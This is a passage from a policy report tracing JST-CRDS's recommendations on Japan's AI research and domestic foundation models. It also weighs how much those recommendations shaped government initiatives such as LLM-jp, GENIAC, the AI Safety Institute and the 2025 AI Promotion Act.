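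- **Own the technology Japan needs.** Japan should have its own AI for its social problems, above all its shrinking workforce, and shouldn't compete head-on with the large foreign companies.
- **Reorganise research.** Basic AI research now needs large teams, large computers and people from many disciplines.

In 2023, CRDS argued that Japan needed a domestic model of some kind because depending on others was risky. Its policy on ownership now defines the technology Japan should own by its purpose, and gives up on matching the biggest companies. This aim is more realistic but vague. An ageing country needs help with office work, care, transport and much else, and a good general-purpose model from abroad might do a lot of it.

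The proposal then names four research tasks: the basic principles and design of new models; technology for dealing with conflicts between AI and society; new ways of doing science and solving problems; and the proper relationship between AI and people. CRDS compares the first two to the two wheels of a cart. The third is meant to turn the results of those two into something society can use. The fourth belongs mainly to the humanities and social sciences. CRDS expects it to shape the requirements for the technical work and to change as the technology does.

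### The advice of 2025

The 2025 edition keeps the three measures and adds an explanation of why Japan fell behind in generative AI. JST-CRDS considers Japan's failure to adapt to three changes in AI research a major reason. The research had become too large for a single university laboratory, it had sped up so much that notable results appeared every few weeks, and the leading companies had stopped publishing much of what they knew.

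Most of the new advice concerns how Japan organises research, and it repeats an eight-part list from the 2024 proposal. CRDS wants institutions to cooperate and share large computers, such as the public machines ABCI and Fugaku. It also wants them to pool data and models, work openly with other countries, involve the humanities, set up a central hub, run funding programmes flexibly, and train and attract more people.

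CRDS wants funders to reward data sharing, because a laboratory that has paid to collect data has little reason to give it away, but it admits that nobody has settled how to do this. It also says that a few people do most of the work when Japan takes part in international talks on AI rules, and it asks for staff to support them. It wants social scientists to join projects at the beginning, and sometimes lead them, instead of checking the ethics at the end.

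Better organisation would help Japan use its money well. CRDS accepts that Japanese universities and companies can't currently match the funds of the large American firms, and cooperation will only partly close that gap.

### What the government did, and how much of it came from CRDS

CRDS had the chance to influence policy. On 21 June 2023, a month before the second edition appeared, it presented its ideas on foundation models and AI-driven science to MEXT's committee on basic research. Six weeks later, the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel, received a draft list of measures to deal with AI's risks, promote its use and strengthen its development.

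The last two resemble CRDS's advice, but the council had published a first outline of the issues in May, before the presentation. CRDS had also taken its summary of other countries' positions from a paper for the council's first meeting. So CRDS got at least some of the ideas from the government.

Work on domestic models had also begun before CRDS's advice came out. In May 2023, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) brought universities and companies together in a study group on language models, which CRDS mentions in the second edition as already under way. The group grew into the LLM-jp project, which released a model with 13 billion parameters that October and one with 172 billion in December 2024. The larger model was only about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in 2020, but it served two of CRDS's purposes because the project builds its models openly and studies how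 they work.

The economy ministry funded a broader programme, GENIAC, which it launched in February 2024 to help developers get computing power. The programme supported ten organisations in its first round, including NII, and twenty in its second. JST-CRDS reports that one company, Preferred Elements, trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch and that the model outperformed GPT-3.5. The second round included more specialised models, for uses such as drug discovery, animation and climate services. This fits CRDS's advice about models for particular fields, but CRDS doesn't claim credit for it.

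Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. CRDS had called for safety standards and outside evaluation of AI in 2018, but Japan more likely opened the institute when it did because Britain and the United States had announced their own in November 2023, around the time of Britain's international AI safety summit.

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act set up a government headquarters for AI under the prime minister and relies on guidance and cooperation, with no fines for noncompliance. In December 2025 the Cabinet adopted the first national AI plan under the act, which calls for more use of AI, stronger development at home, leadership on governance and continuing changes in society. CRDS had recommended much the same, but these aims are so broad that most advisers would have done so.

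MEXT's trustworthy AI objective of March 2020, described earlier, is a better case for influence, although the claim that it matches CRDS's proposals comes from CRDS itself. CRDS also says that its 2021 call for scientific fields to cooperate on AI-driven science met a need that researchers increasingly recognised. Researchers later founded their own initiative, and the government expanded its support for AI in science. CRDS describes these as separate movements and hopes they will join up.
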